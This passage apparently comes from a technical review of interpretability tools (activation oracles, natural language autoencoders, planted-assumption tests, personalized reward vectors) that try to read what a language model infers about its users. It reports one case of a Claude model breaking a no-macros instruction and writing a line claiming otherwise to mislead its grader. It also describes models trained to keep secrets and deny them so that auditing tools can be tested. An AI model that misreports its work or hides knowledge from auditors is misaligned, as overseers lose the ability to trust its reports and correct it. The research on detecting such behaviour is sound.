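The most realistic test used PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations whose participants had described themselves in a survey. The decoder for the smaller Llama matched participants' stated gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking Llama outright. The decoder matched Llama's revealed belief 73% of the time. That was better than a linear probe trained on the truth about users, as probes usually are, in this case their stated genders. The decoder did better even though it was trained on revealed beliefs from quite different, synthetic conversations.

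The 73% is the better measure of the decoder, because Choi and colleagues built the decoder to match the model's belief about the user, whether or not that belief was true. We can infer little from the two figures about how often Llama was right. If we treat gender as having two values and assume both figures cover the same conversations, Llama's beliefs could have matched the stated genders anywhere from 34% to 88% of the time.

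Revealed belief was hard to measure in real conversations because the follow-up request can create the belief it's supposed to reveal. When Choi and colleagues asked the model to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. Only two requests worked, a Wikipedia-style summary of the user's life and the user's obituary, and they worked only for gender and only with the smaller Llama. Choi and colleagues also dropped conversations in which the two requests gave different answers, so the 73% excludes users about whom Llama had no settled belief.

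Revealed belief is based on behaviour, so it can't separate the goal a model infers from the goal it acts on. Kwon's models often encoded that the user wanted recognition but offered feedback anyway. A judge reading those replies would conclude that the models had assumed the user wanted feedback, and a decoder trained on such labels would learn to report that goal instead of the one the models had inferred.

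SynthSys covers what users are like, such as how often they exercise, much more than what they want from a particular answer. To extend the method to goals, researchers would need follow-up prompts that reveal the inferred goal without changing it. "Write the reply I was hoping for" invites the model to reconsider the goal. Asking it to cut its last reply to one sentence might be safer, since the sentence it keeps suggests what it thought the birdhouse's maker cared about. *PRISM*, a newer decoder unrelated to the conversation dataset of the same name, comes closer to decoding goals. It is designed to recover all the instructions, prohibitions and subgoals active in a model working as an agent, including subgoals the model inferred without being told.

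### A reading that can't steer

Choi and colleagues compared a decoder that reads one middle layer of the smaller Llama with a decoder that reads all layers. Neither was clearly better at reading the user's attributes, but they differed sharply when used for steering.

To make Llama treat a Swiss user as living in Lebanon, the researchers wrote ten questions and answers such as "What country does the assistant think the user lives in? Lebanon". They adjusted Llama's activations in 20 small steps, each making the decoder more likely to give those answers, then put the altered activations back into Llama and measured its revealed belief again. With the all-layer decoder, Llama's behaviour shifted to the target for most pairs of attributes. With the single-layer decoder, the decoder's answer changed to Lebanon, but Llama's behaviour changed much less.

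The adjustment changed the reading without changing much that Llama acts on. This may be because the other layers still carried the original country, but the experiment doesn't establish this. High reading scores also didn't guarantee good steering. A decoder that Choi and colleagues trained on the original, general LatentQA data read one set of synthetic self-descriptions almost perfectly but steered worse than the decoders trained on SynthSys.

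A different intervention gave a better result for the single-layer decoder. Using a separate circuit-tracing method, Choi and colleagues found small groups of neurons that affect which country Llama infers a user is from: 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When they increased the France neurons' activations, Llama became more likely to treat the user as French. Both decoders' readings followed the change fairly closely, though their training had included no such interventions.

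The single-layer decoder could track a change of belief that began elsewhere in the network, but it failed when the researchers optimised the activations against it. Developers should therefore be wary of training a chatbot to make a decoder output the right goal, because the training could change the decoder's output without changing the chatbot's behaviour.

### Oracles and their confidence

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains oracles on LatentQA's questions and adds classification tasks and a task that needs no labels, in which the oracle predicts the words around the point where an activation came from. Each added kind of data improved the results on unfamiliar tests. In one of these tests, an oracle named a secret word that another model had learned to hint at but never say.

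An oracle doesn't receive the activation unchanged. As Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) explain in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, the oracle has its own activation *r* at the position where the foreign activation *h* goes in, and the two are combined as

r̃ = r + s‖r‖ · h / ‖h‖

where *s* is normally 1. If *r* is (3, 4), its length is 5. With *h* = (0, 2), the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9), and *h* = (0, 20) would give exactly the same. The oracle learns the direction of the activation but not its length, so if a model encoded the strength of a wish partly in the length, the oracle would miss it.

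Oracles produce an answer even when they have detected nothing. Torrielli and colleagues tested ways to tell good answers from bad ones, using four oracles and the secret-word game, where each answer is either right or wrong. The oracles were right on 17% to 65% of the samples. Asking them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 did not help identify the right answers. In one pair of samples, an oracle reported 100% confidence for both the correct answer and a wrong one, and its average confidence was higher for wrong answers.

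Repeating the question worked better. Torrielli and colleagues asked an oracle the same question 20 times, with some randomness, and used the share of the most common answer as its confidence. For the same two samples, the correct answer got 75% confidence and the wrong one got 10%. The best method was to give the oracle a list of all 20 possible words and score each one. This improved accuracy for every oracle and more than doubled it for one, apparently because generic words such as "secret" no longer took probability away from the right answer.

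Both methods have problems when applied to goals. Counting repeated answers requires a rule for when two answers are the same, since "she wants honest feedback" and "she's after criticism" should count as agreement. A list of candidate goals has the same limitation as the probe. If the woman wants a buyer and the list contains only praise, criticism and advice, the oracle will still choose one of those, perhaps with high confidence. Accuracy also depends on which layer the activations come from. One oracle was right 41% of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through the model, but only 6% with activations from halfway.

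In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which one part turns a model's activation into a short list of concepts that people can read, and another part answers questions from that list. They train both parts together to predict the model's behaviour, so the list favours concepts that help with that prediction. The trained decoders revealed concepts that researchers had planted in a model and hints it had secretly used.

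A sceptical reader can check the decoder's answer against the list. Suppose the answer is that the birdhouse's maker wants criticism. That answer has at least some basis if the list contains "selling handmade goods" and "asking for honesty", but it is probably a guess if the list contains only "garden" and "wood".

### Descriptions without a question

Questions and labels both require researchers to know roughly what they are looking for. Natural language autoencoders, the tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to diagnose Claude's unexpected Russian, need neither. They consist of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a written description *z*, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

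L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's output. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer generates several descriptions of each activation, and training favours those that let the reconstructor come closest to the original activation. At the same time, the reconstructor trains on the pairs of descriptions and activations.

The formula does not require readable English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on Claude's summaries of ordinary texts, then penalise the verbalizer for straying too far from that starting point. They measure quality as the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction accounts for. This share was 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and rose to 0.6 to 0.8 with further training.

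In the researchers' tests, the descriptions mentioned traits of users, such as gender and occupation, that a reader could infer from the context. The researchers also looked beyond the Russian conversation to five in which Claude had switched languages. In each, the descriptions referred to the language of the eventual reply long before Claude used it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the tool is probably not just mentioning foreign languages at random.

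Some descriptions concerned someone other than the user. During training, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview broke an instruction not to use macros, then claimed in a line of its program that it had used none. According to the descriptions, the line was meant to mislead whoever graded the task, although nothing in the model's output mentioned a grader. This matters for verification because a model may be estimating what a grader wants as well as, or instead of, what the user wants.

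Researchers can also edit a description and turn it back into an activation. In one experiment, the user asked Claude for an odd number but the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then gave more odd numbers than it did when they added a random vector. The same procedure could test an inferred goal by changing "wants praise" to "wants criticism". However, an edit meant to change a rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" succeeded about half the time and sometimes produced strange phrases.

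Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't directly observe whether Claude suspected that it was being tested, so they checked whether the descriptions changed in the right direction. They compared tests with real use, steered Claude towards and away from the suspicion, and rewrote test questions to look more natural. Mentions of testing in the descriptions rose and fell mostly as expected. A similar study of goals could make a user's wish for criticism gradually more obvious in the message and check whether the descriptions mention it more often. An increase would show that the two are related, but if 20% of the descriptions mentioned criticism, that wouldn't mean the model gave that goal a 20% probability.

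### True, false and merely useful descriptions

The descriptions contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check the statements about the input text, and found that they were right about general themes more often than about details. A description might correctly mention Korean history and then name a source that the text never cites. Claims that reappeared in descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

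No one can check the claim "The model thinks she wants praise" against the text. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction doesn't support it either. Reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but the description can still be wrong about what the activation does.

Suppose there were only two activations, one for writers who want praise and one for writers who want criticism. The verbalizer could describe the first as "a teenager" and the second as "a retired carpenter". The reconstructor would learn which phrase goes with which activation and reconstruct both perfectly, even if the descriptions were false every time.

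Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact words. These tests wouldn't detect the carpenter detail, though, because "un menuisier à la retraite" ("a retired carpenter") identifies the activation just as well.

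*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared true and false accounts of activations from 40 conversations. The true account of an activation won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other activations. In a second test, it won only 56% to 64% of comparisons against fluent accounts of the same activation that contained one, two or four false claims, where guessing would give 50%. The second test is the relevant one for checking an inferred goal, because a wrong goal can differ from the right one in a single claim, as "birdhouse, wants praise" differs from "birdhouse, wants criticism".

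*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that users still rely mainly on the reconstruction score, even though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves warned that nothing in training forces the descriptions to be faithful. Because the score applies to the whole description, a description that gets the birdhouse, the garden and the cheerful tone right can score well even if it gets the writer's wish wrong.

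More training doesn't necessarily improve the descriptions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained several versions of the autoencoder on an open model, Qwen3-8B, for 500 rounds. Results on every test they tracked improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and how Qwen had solved a mathematics problem. They suggest that details useful to an auditor may do little for reconstruction, so other details displace them. A user's goal could be such a detail, so its absence from a description is weak evidence that the model hasn't inferred one.

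Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false claims. At the end of training, they used another model to reward verifiably true claims and penalise verifiably false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, with little loss except that they less often identified concepts the researchers had injected. Applying the same reward throughout training made the descriptions vague instead.

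The judge could check claims only against the text and its likely continuations. It was told neither to reward nor to penalize claims about an author's intent or the model's inner state, which are the ones that matter for an inferred goal. A description from the improved version could therefore be more reliable about the birdhouse but no more reliable about what the model thought the birdhouse's maker wanted.

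Finally, researchers have to choose which activations to describe. Describing one activation can take about 500 tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover conversations of more than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text before describing them. This helped with information present throughout the stretch, such as Qwen's apparent recognition that it was inventing a fact. It made results worse for secret words, which the descriptions mentioned mainly at the start of the reply. If a goal appeared at only one of 16 positions, averaging would reduce its signal to a sixteenth.

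### Guessing from the text

A decoder can correctly report the model's belief without reading that belief from the activations. Like a powerful probe, it might reconstruct the text "It works now, I think" from the activations and then infer for itself that the writer probably wants criticism. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this the text-inversion confound. The decoder's answer would match the model's inference whenever both reached the obvious conclusion, but it would be wrong when the model had inferred something unusual.

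The question can also suggest the answer. If researchers ask an oracle whether the model inferred that the user was Russian, the oracle can answer yes because that sounds plausible. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider their unprompted descriptions stronger evidence. Rewording a question shifted the scores of oracles they trained by up to ten percentage points. They acknowledge that a verbalizer could in principle draw conclusions that aren't in the activation.

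Researchers can measure how much a decoder adds by comparing it with a reader who has the text but no activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Would this change your answer?*. They collected surprising behaviours of language models, mostly in response to real users' prompts, and changed the prompts to see what caused each behaviour. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

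Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which changes would matter. In one condition it saw only the original conversation. In the others it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a few labelled features. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either of the two models the researchers studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

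The tools revealed useful information in some cases but misled Claude in others. Their output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but the autoencoder's descriptions stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. A description of the birdhouse conversation might similarly mention a wish for criticism and a list of flaws without showing that the wish led to the list.

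The decoders may still recover some information despite this result. Predicting the effect of a changed prompt is harder than reporting what a model believes now, and the activations may hold little information about what the model would have done with other words. The same kinds of tools do help auditors with models that researchers have trained to hide something. Claude Opus 4.8 is also much better at reading text than the models under study, so a tool has less to add.

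The descriptions did help a weaker reader. Bazzani and Mossing removed texts that gave the answer away and asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate from descriptions of its activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. The activations may contain conclusions about an author that Qwen can't report when asked, though some of the conclusions may have come from the verbalizer instead.

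*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, gives some independent reason to expect such unreported conclusions. It reports that Claude can report on and reason with a small set of its representations, and that a much larger amount of its processing is automatic. If a guess about the user's goal is part of that automatic processing, Claude would leave it out of its own account, and researchers would need a decoder or an intervention to find it.

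A comparison for goals should use a model that reads only the text and resembles the model under study. Choi and colleagues' decoder began as a copy of Llama, so if it reconstructed the conversation and guessed from that, it would tend to make the same mistakes as Llama. Its 73% agreement with Llama's beliefs doesn't rule this out. The fairest comparison would be with another copy of Llama, trained the same way as the decoder but given the conversation's text instead of the activations.

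Only conversations in which the decoder and the text-only reader disagree can show which is more accurate. Suppose they give different answers in 15 of 100 conversations, and the decoder matches the model's revealed belief in 12 of the 15. If both were equally accurate, the decoder would do that well less than 2% of the time. Researchers can produce more disagreements by altering the activations without changing the text, as Choi and colleagues did with the France neurons. The text-only reader would not change its answer, but the decoder's answer should change with the model's behaviour.

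## Tests on models whose hidden inference is known

Researchers can plant an inference in a model to test whether a tool reads the activations or only guesses from the text. They might train one copy to assume every user wants praise and another to assume every user wants criticism. If both copies receive the same message about a birdhouse, a tool that uses only the text has to give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about at least one. A tool that reads activations can be right about both. The researchers can score the answers because they know what they trained each copy to assume.

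This kind of test checks only whether a reading matches what the model assumes. The planted assumption doesn't come from anything the user wrote, so the test can't show how well models infer what people want. Researchers also have to confirm that the training worked, because a tool that finds nothing is correct if the model never learned the assumption.

### A model that assumes its user's gender and denies it

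Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge without revealing it. The kind closest to a model with an inferred user goal is a version of Google's open model Gemma 2 9B that assumes all its users have the same gender. Its training data included 500 questions whose best answer depends on the user's gender, such as how much iron the user needs each day. The model trained to assume female users learned to answer 18 mg, and the one trained to assume male users learned to answer 8 mg. The questions never stated the user's gender, so the model could improve its answers only by learning to assume one. Another 150 examples taught it to decline when users asked what gender they were. The researchers also mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat.

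To check that the training had worked, the researchers asked the models 400 two-choice questions whose correct answers differed for men and women. Ordinary Gemma did little better than chance. The trained versions did about as well as ordinary Gemma did when the prompt stated the user's gender.

The researchers then compared tools by how much they helped an auditor, a smaller language model that had to guess the gender from a single exchange. In the test below, the user asked the model directly for the gender and the model usually refused. The results are averages over the female and male versions, so an auditor that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

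| Extra information for the auditor | Looks inside the model? | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% |
| Vocabulary words most similar to the activations | Yes | 58% |
| Words the model would predict from a middle layer | Yes | 66% |
| Descriptions of active sparse-autoencoder features | Yes | 87% |
| The model's completion of an answer the researchers began | No | 95% |
| The model's completion of the user's next message | No | 98% |

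The last two methods use only text. In the first, the researchers write the beginning of the model's answer, up to a phrase such as "My secret is:", and the model finishes it. In the second, the model continues a user message that begins to state the gender. Training to keep the secret seems to affect mainly what the model writes as the assistant, so the model reveals the gender when it writes as the user.

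Text-only methods also did better on a second kind of model, which follows an encoded instruction in its prompt but refuses to decode it. The best text-only method scored 97%, against 52% for the best internal tool. The third kind of model gives hints about a secret word. While it was giving hints, most internal tools raised the auditor's score at naming the word from 42% to about 85%, but when users demanded the word, the auditor named it at most 7% of the time with any method. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a demand without using the word, so its activations may not contain the word while it refuses. A researcher looking for an inferred goal should therefore read the activations while the model is writing something that depends on the goal.

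Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on the same three kinds of model. The oracles beat the other internal tools on all three. They matched or beat the best text-only method on two, but fell short of it on the encoded instruction, where they scored 59%. Whether internal tools outperform text-only methods therefore depends on both the tool and the secret.

These scores also depend on tuning against known answers. Cywiński and colleagues tried ten ways of beginning the model's answer about gender and kept the best one. Success on their validation prompts ranged from 45% to 88%. An oracle that Karvonen and colleagues trained on a narrower set of questions identified the gender 91% of the time with its best learning rate and 65% with the next best. Nobody can tune a tool this way against a real user's goal, because the goal is what the tool is supposed to find. Researchers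 could tune on one set of planted models and report results on another set with different assumptions.

Beginning an ordinary model's reply with "You were hoping for" could also create the goal it is meant to reveal, as some of Choi and colleagues' follow-up requests did. The gender models did have a definite assumption, so this test couldn't penalise a method for producing one where none existed.

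A second test by Karvonen and colleagues shows how much a decoder can miss. They trained models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, such as each person's favourite food. They then gave a model only a name and asked an oracle for the facts, so the oracle could not guess them from the text. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time on average, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The open models themselves correctly answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people. Some of the oracles' errors may have occurred because a model that reads only a name may not yet have retrieved the person's favourite food.

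### A decoder that learned not to report

One might expect a decoder to read a model best if it trained on that model's own activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play the secret-word game with one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. For each copy, they trained an oracle on that copy's activations, using the same questions every time. They also trained one oracle on the original Qwen. These are the results for copies that gave helpful hints and had trained on nothing except the game:

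| The oracle trained on activations from | Names the secret word | Names the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The blind spot depends on which word the oracle trained with. Bersia and Gaintseva also trained copies to hide both "leaf" and "moon". An oracle from a "leaf" copy gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while an oracle from a "moon" copy did the reverse.

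A likely reason is that all the activations the oracle trained on contained a trace of the secret word, but the trace rarely helped it answer questions. The oracle would then learn to ignore the trace during training.

The information still seems to reach the oracle. When the "leaf" oracle read hints from a "leaf" copy, its late layers ranked "leaf" 8,788th among possible next tokens, whereas the original model's oracle ranked it third. A probe on the same late layer still identified which of the five words the activations came from 93% of the time, almost as often as in the original model's oracle. But the same copies supplied both training and test examples, so the probe may have learned to identify the copy rather than the word. Better evidence is that undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the secret word more consistently than undoing it anywhere else.

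Suppose a company trains its chatbot to be encouraging, and the chatbot comes to assume that everyone wants praise. Because that assumption is present in every conversation, a decoder trained on this chatbot might learn to omit it. The decoder could still detect when one user wants criticism, because that varies between conversations. The company would have a better chance of finding the constant assumption with a decoder trained on the model from before this training.

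Bersia and Gaintseva studied only one base model and five words. In copies trained to refuse requests for the word, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

### Why planted assumptions may be easier to find

An assumption that researchers train into a model may leave a much clearer trace than one the model forms during a conversation. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models trained on narrow material, including false facts about baking, risky financial advice and the secret-word game. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text and averaged the differences between their activations at the first five tokens.

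These averages revealed the subject of the training, even though the web text was unrelated to it. When the researchers added them to a model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its training data. An AI agent with access to this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

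Minder and colleagues think overfitting causes the trace. If every training example concerns baking, a model can improve its predictions by encoding "baking" all the time. When they removed this constant component from three models, all three got worse at predicting their training data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing in one unrelated example for every ten narrow ones weakened the trace considerably, and when the amounts were equal, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. The mixing also made one of the models learn the false facts less well. Broad training of the kind that produces chatbots left little or no trace.

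In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word models without unrelated chat, which made the internal tools unrealistically effective. Bersia and Gaintseva's largest reported effect comes from copies trained only on the game, so it may also depend on an unusually strong trace. But their oracles still had blind spots on the two-word copies when half of the training data was ordinary chat.

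More unrelated data doesn't remove every difference between planted models and ordinary ones. The gender models carry the same assumption from one conversation to the next, while an ordinary model has to infer what the birdhouse maker wants from her words. If it looks up her words again whenever it needs them, as Kamdar's experiment on users' beliefs suggested, the inferred goal may be readable only at certain tokens. A high score on planted models is therefore weak evidence that a tool will find ordinary inferences, though there is little reason to trust a tool elsewhere if it fails even on planted models.

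### A hidden state in ordinary-looking text

An experiment from August 2026 comes closer to the ordinary case, because the hidden fact changes within a text and a model has to infer it from the words. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while steering it along one of eight directions. The directions had no obvious meaning and were unrelated to one another. At each token, the current direction had a 95% chance of staying the same, so it lasted about 20 tokens on average. When it changed, it moved to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring.

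Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on these documents without giving it any information about the directions. The task resembles a chatbot's when it reads a user's message. In both cases, something hidden influences the writer's choice of words, and information about it would help predict what comes next.

Because Jerpelea controlled the writing process, an ideal observer can calculate how probable each direction is at every token. Let *b*ₜ(*j*) be the probability of direction *j* after token *t*, *T*ᵢⱼ the chance of moving from direction *i* to *j*, and *P*ⱼ(*x*ₜ) the probability that Gemma, steered along *j*, writes the token *x*ₜ after the preceding text. Then

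bₜ(j) ∝ Pⱼ(xₜ) · Σᵢ bₜ₋₁(i) Tᵢⱼ

where the sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

The same calculation works for goals. Suppose a writer wants either praise or criticism, has a 95% chance of keeping the same goal from one word to the next, and has so far seemed 90% likely to want praise. Allowing for a change of mind lowers this to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. If her next word is four times as likely to come from someone who wants criticism as from someone who wants praise, the probability that she wants praise falls to 0.86 / (0.86 + 4 × 0.14), or about 0.61.

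A linear probe on the small transformer predicted the ideal observer's probabilities with an *R*² of 0.49. The probe's most probable direction was the true one at 57.7% of tokens, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and about 12.5% for guessing. The probe's accuracy was therefore 71% of the way from guessing to the best possible score.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing an inference with the right answer, because Jerpelea knows both the true state and what an ideal observer would conclude from the text. On about 24% of tokens, even the ideal observer chooses the wrong direction, so the transformer can't be faulted for doing the same. On at least 18%, the observer is right and the probe's answer is wrong. In those cases either the transformer or the probe failed, and the experiment doesn't show which, because the probe was trained on the observer's probabilities.

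A second transformer, trained on documents where each of the same eight directions could change to any of the other seven, helps show what the first had learned. It reached an *R*² of 0.41 on the original documents, so most of the first transformer's score comes from recognising the directions and only about 0.08 from knowing which ones tend to follow each other. The two transformers did equally well before the first change in a document, when knowing the order doesn't help.

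Averaging activations can also mislead when the hidden state changes partway through a text. Jerpelea's averages for the eight directions at first formed a neat ring, apparently because the transformer still carried traces of the previous direction just after a change. When the averages used only the text before the first change, the neat ring disappeared, although a weaker one remained. Averages for users who want criticism would be contaminated in the same way if many of them had wanted praise a few sentences earlier.

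Jerpelea ran no interventions, so the results don't show that the transformer uses its estimate to predict the next token. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes a way to test this in a simpler artificial language with three hidden states. Researchers can calculate the correct prediction for any set of probabilities over the states, so they can alter the network's estimate and check whether its prediction changes to the correct one for the new estimate.

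### Planting a goal

To test tools for reading users' goals, researchers would have to combine the strengths of these experiments. They could train a model on conversations with simulated users whose wishes they control and vary between conversations. A constant trace would then help the model little, which would remove the easiest artefact that Minder and colleagues found.

The cues should sometimes conflict. Suppose users are equally likely to want praise or criticism, a warm tone favours praise by 7 to 3, and a remark about selling the birdhouse favours criticism by 4 to 1. If the cues are independent given what the user wants, a user whose message contains both has a 12/19, or 63%, probability of wanting criticism. A tool that uses only the stronger cue would report 80%. The wishes should also vary in degree, so that a tool has to distinguish a user who wants one suggestion from one who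 wants a thorough critique. Some users should change their minds midway, to show how quickly the model and the tool each update.

Some of the planted inferences have to be wrong. Researchers could train one copy of the model to treat any mention of a gift as a sign that the writer wants criticism. When a writer says the birdhouse is for her mother, a faithful tool should report "criticism" for this copy, while a tool that infers the wish from the text will report "praise". They could train another copy to infer the wish correctly but ignore it in its replies. A tool that reads the inferred goal should still report the right wish for that copy, and one that only predicts behaviour should fail.

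None of the experiments described here meets all these conditions. Jerpelea's hidden state changes midway and has a computable right answer, but it isn't a goal, and the transformer only continues text. The gender models adapt their replies to an assumption about the user, but the assumption has two possible values and never changes. Bersia and Gaintseva say that future work on decoders should include hidden variables that change.

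## Prediction tests where the goal is an explicit vector

An explicit goal vector is easier to test than a goal hidden in activations, because researchers know where it is. They compute it from some of a user's choices and check whether it helps predict her other choices. If it does, the vector contains information about this user, though that information may not be her goal.

### From past choices to a vector

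Training on human feedback usually fits one reward function to all users. If half the users want criticism and half want praise, a single function averages their preferences and predicts neither group's. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) instead give each user a vector *z*.

The encoder receives several comparisons made by the same person, each with two responses and a label for the one she chose. A language model turns each response, together with its prompt, into a vector. A small network combines the two vectors from each comparison, and attention merges the comparisons. The encoder then outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each coordinate of *z*. These describe a bell-shaped distribution, which should be wide when her choices reveal little about her.

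Training draws a *z* from this distribution, and the reward model uses it to predict which of two responses she chose. If *D* stands for her past comparisons, training maximises

E[ log p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x, z) ] − β · KL( q(z | D) ‖ p(z) )

averaged over all users. The first term is the average log probability that the model gives to her actual choices, with *y*₁ as the response she chose. It is close to 0 when the predictions are confident and right. In the second term, *q*(*z* | *D*) is the encoder's distribution for this user, and *p*(*z*) is a prior distribution shared by everyone, typically with mean 0 and variance 1. KL measures how far the first is from the second, and β sets how much that distance costs.

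For a single coordinate with this prior, the distance is

KL = ½ ( μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ² )

If the choices of the birdhouse's maker give μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the distance is about 0.82. It would be 0 for a user whose distribution stayed at the prior. Telling users apart therefore adds a penalty, and training favours it only if the predictions improve enough. If the model ignores *z*, it gives each choice a probability of 0.5, and the average log probability is −0.69. If *z* raises the typical probability to 0.9, the average becomes −0.11. The improvement of 0.59 outweighs the penalty as long as β is below about 0.7.

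The model that acts on the user's behalf can take *z* as an input too. Poddar and colleagues trained such models for simulated robots, which had to work out, for example, where a user wanted a bowl. For language, they trained only reward models. These are the accuracies for reward models based on GPT-2:

| Simulated users | One reward for everybody | Reward that depends on *z* |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups who disagree about cats and dogs | 63% | 100% |
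| Two groups, one choosing by helpfulness and one by honesty | 50% | 75% |
| Four groups, each choosing by a different quality | 53% | 61% |

### What better prediction shows

The encoder must have extracted something about each user that carries over to new comparisons. Poddar and colleagues confirmed this by reversing some of the labels given to the encoder. The model still beat the single reward function when a quarter of the labels were reversed. It lost that advantage when half were reversed, which left no information about the user in the labels.

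This kind of evidence requires testing *z* on different choices from the ones that produced it, since *z* could otherwise store the answers. For this reason, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) splits each user's comparisons into a reference set and a target set.

Even a clean result is weak evidence of what *z* means. For the helpfulness and honesty groups, Poddar and colleagues removed all pairs on which the groups agreed, so each group's choices are the reverse of the other's, and *z* only has to encode which group a user belongs to. The predictions would be the same whether *z* meant "values honesty", "prefers the less helpful answer" or just "group two". The users are also simulated, so the score can't show how well the method infers what real people want.

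### Vectors that the model ignores

A reward model can take *z* as an input without using it. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found this failure, called posterior collapse, in variational preference learning. On the helpfulness and honesty data, the two groups' vectors merged into a single cluster. The study suggests two causes. Noisy choices make it hard for the encoder to learn a stable vector, and the reward model already receives the full prompt and response, so it can predict fairly well without the vector. The penalty also encourages collapse, because it is zero when the encoder gives every user the prior. Poddar and colleagues had set β to 0 for this data, which removes the penalty but leaves the other two causes.

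The study's test for collapse creates an imaginary user with opposite tastes by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every comparison. If the encoder has captured the user's preferences, the swap should change *z*. In the cats and dogs task, a system based on Llama-3.2-3B gave the opposite user a mean of about −μ. A system based on Llama-3.1-8B gave both users the same mean and variance, so its vector contained no information about which animal each user preferred.

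The study then proposes training the encoder to produce opposite means for opposite users. That may prevent collapse, but it makes the same test much less informative, because the encoder is now trained to pass it. The vectors could still have no effect on the reward model's predictions, so researchers also need to examine those predictions.

They can do this by giving the model the wrong vector. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) keeps the trained model and the test questions fixed and compares a user's own vector with another user's and with the average over all training users. It adds a separate model trained on the same data without any user vectors. The extra comparisons matter because a wrong vector can do harm. Consider two invented systems:

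| Vector | Accuracy of system A | Accuracy of system B |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 75% | 62% |
| Another user's | 58% | 45% |
| The average user's | 60% | 60% |
| None (separate model) | 60% | 60% |

In both systems, the user's own vector beats another user's by 17 points. In A, most of that gap comes from the right vector improving results. In B, the right vector adds only 2 points, and the other 15 come from the wrong vector making results worse. *VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from a few survey answers, tunes its system to increase the difference between results with users' own vectors and with shuffled ones. A system could score well on that measure mainly because wrong vectors hurt its results, as in B.

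Another option is to remove the input altogether. Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ONELATENT*, on a recommendation system for the video app Kuaishou that places three special tokens between a user's history and the recommendation. The tokens are the same for every user, so they can't be swapped between users, but the researchers could delete, reorder or replace them. With the tokens intact, the right item was among the system's 64 best suggestions in 19.9% of cases. With random ordinary words instead, the figure was 19.4% to 19.5%. The recommendations depend only slightly on the tokens because the model can still use the user's history directly. A chatbot that receives both a goal vector and the whole conversation could depend just as little on the vector.

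### Different vectors with the same predictions

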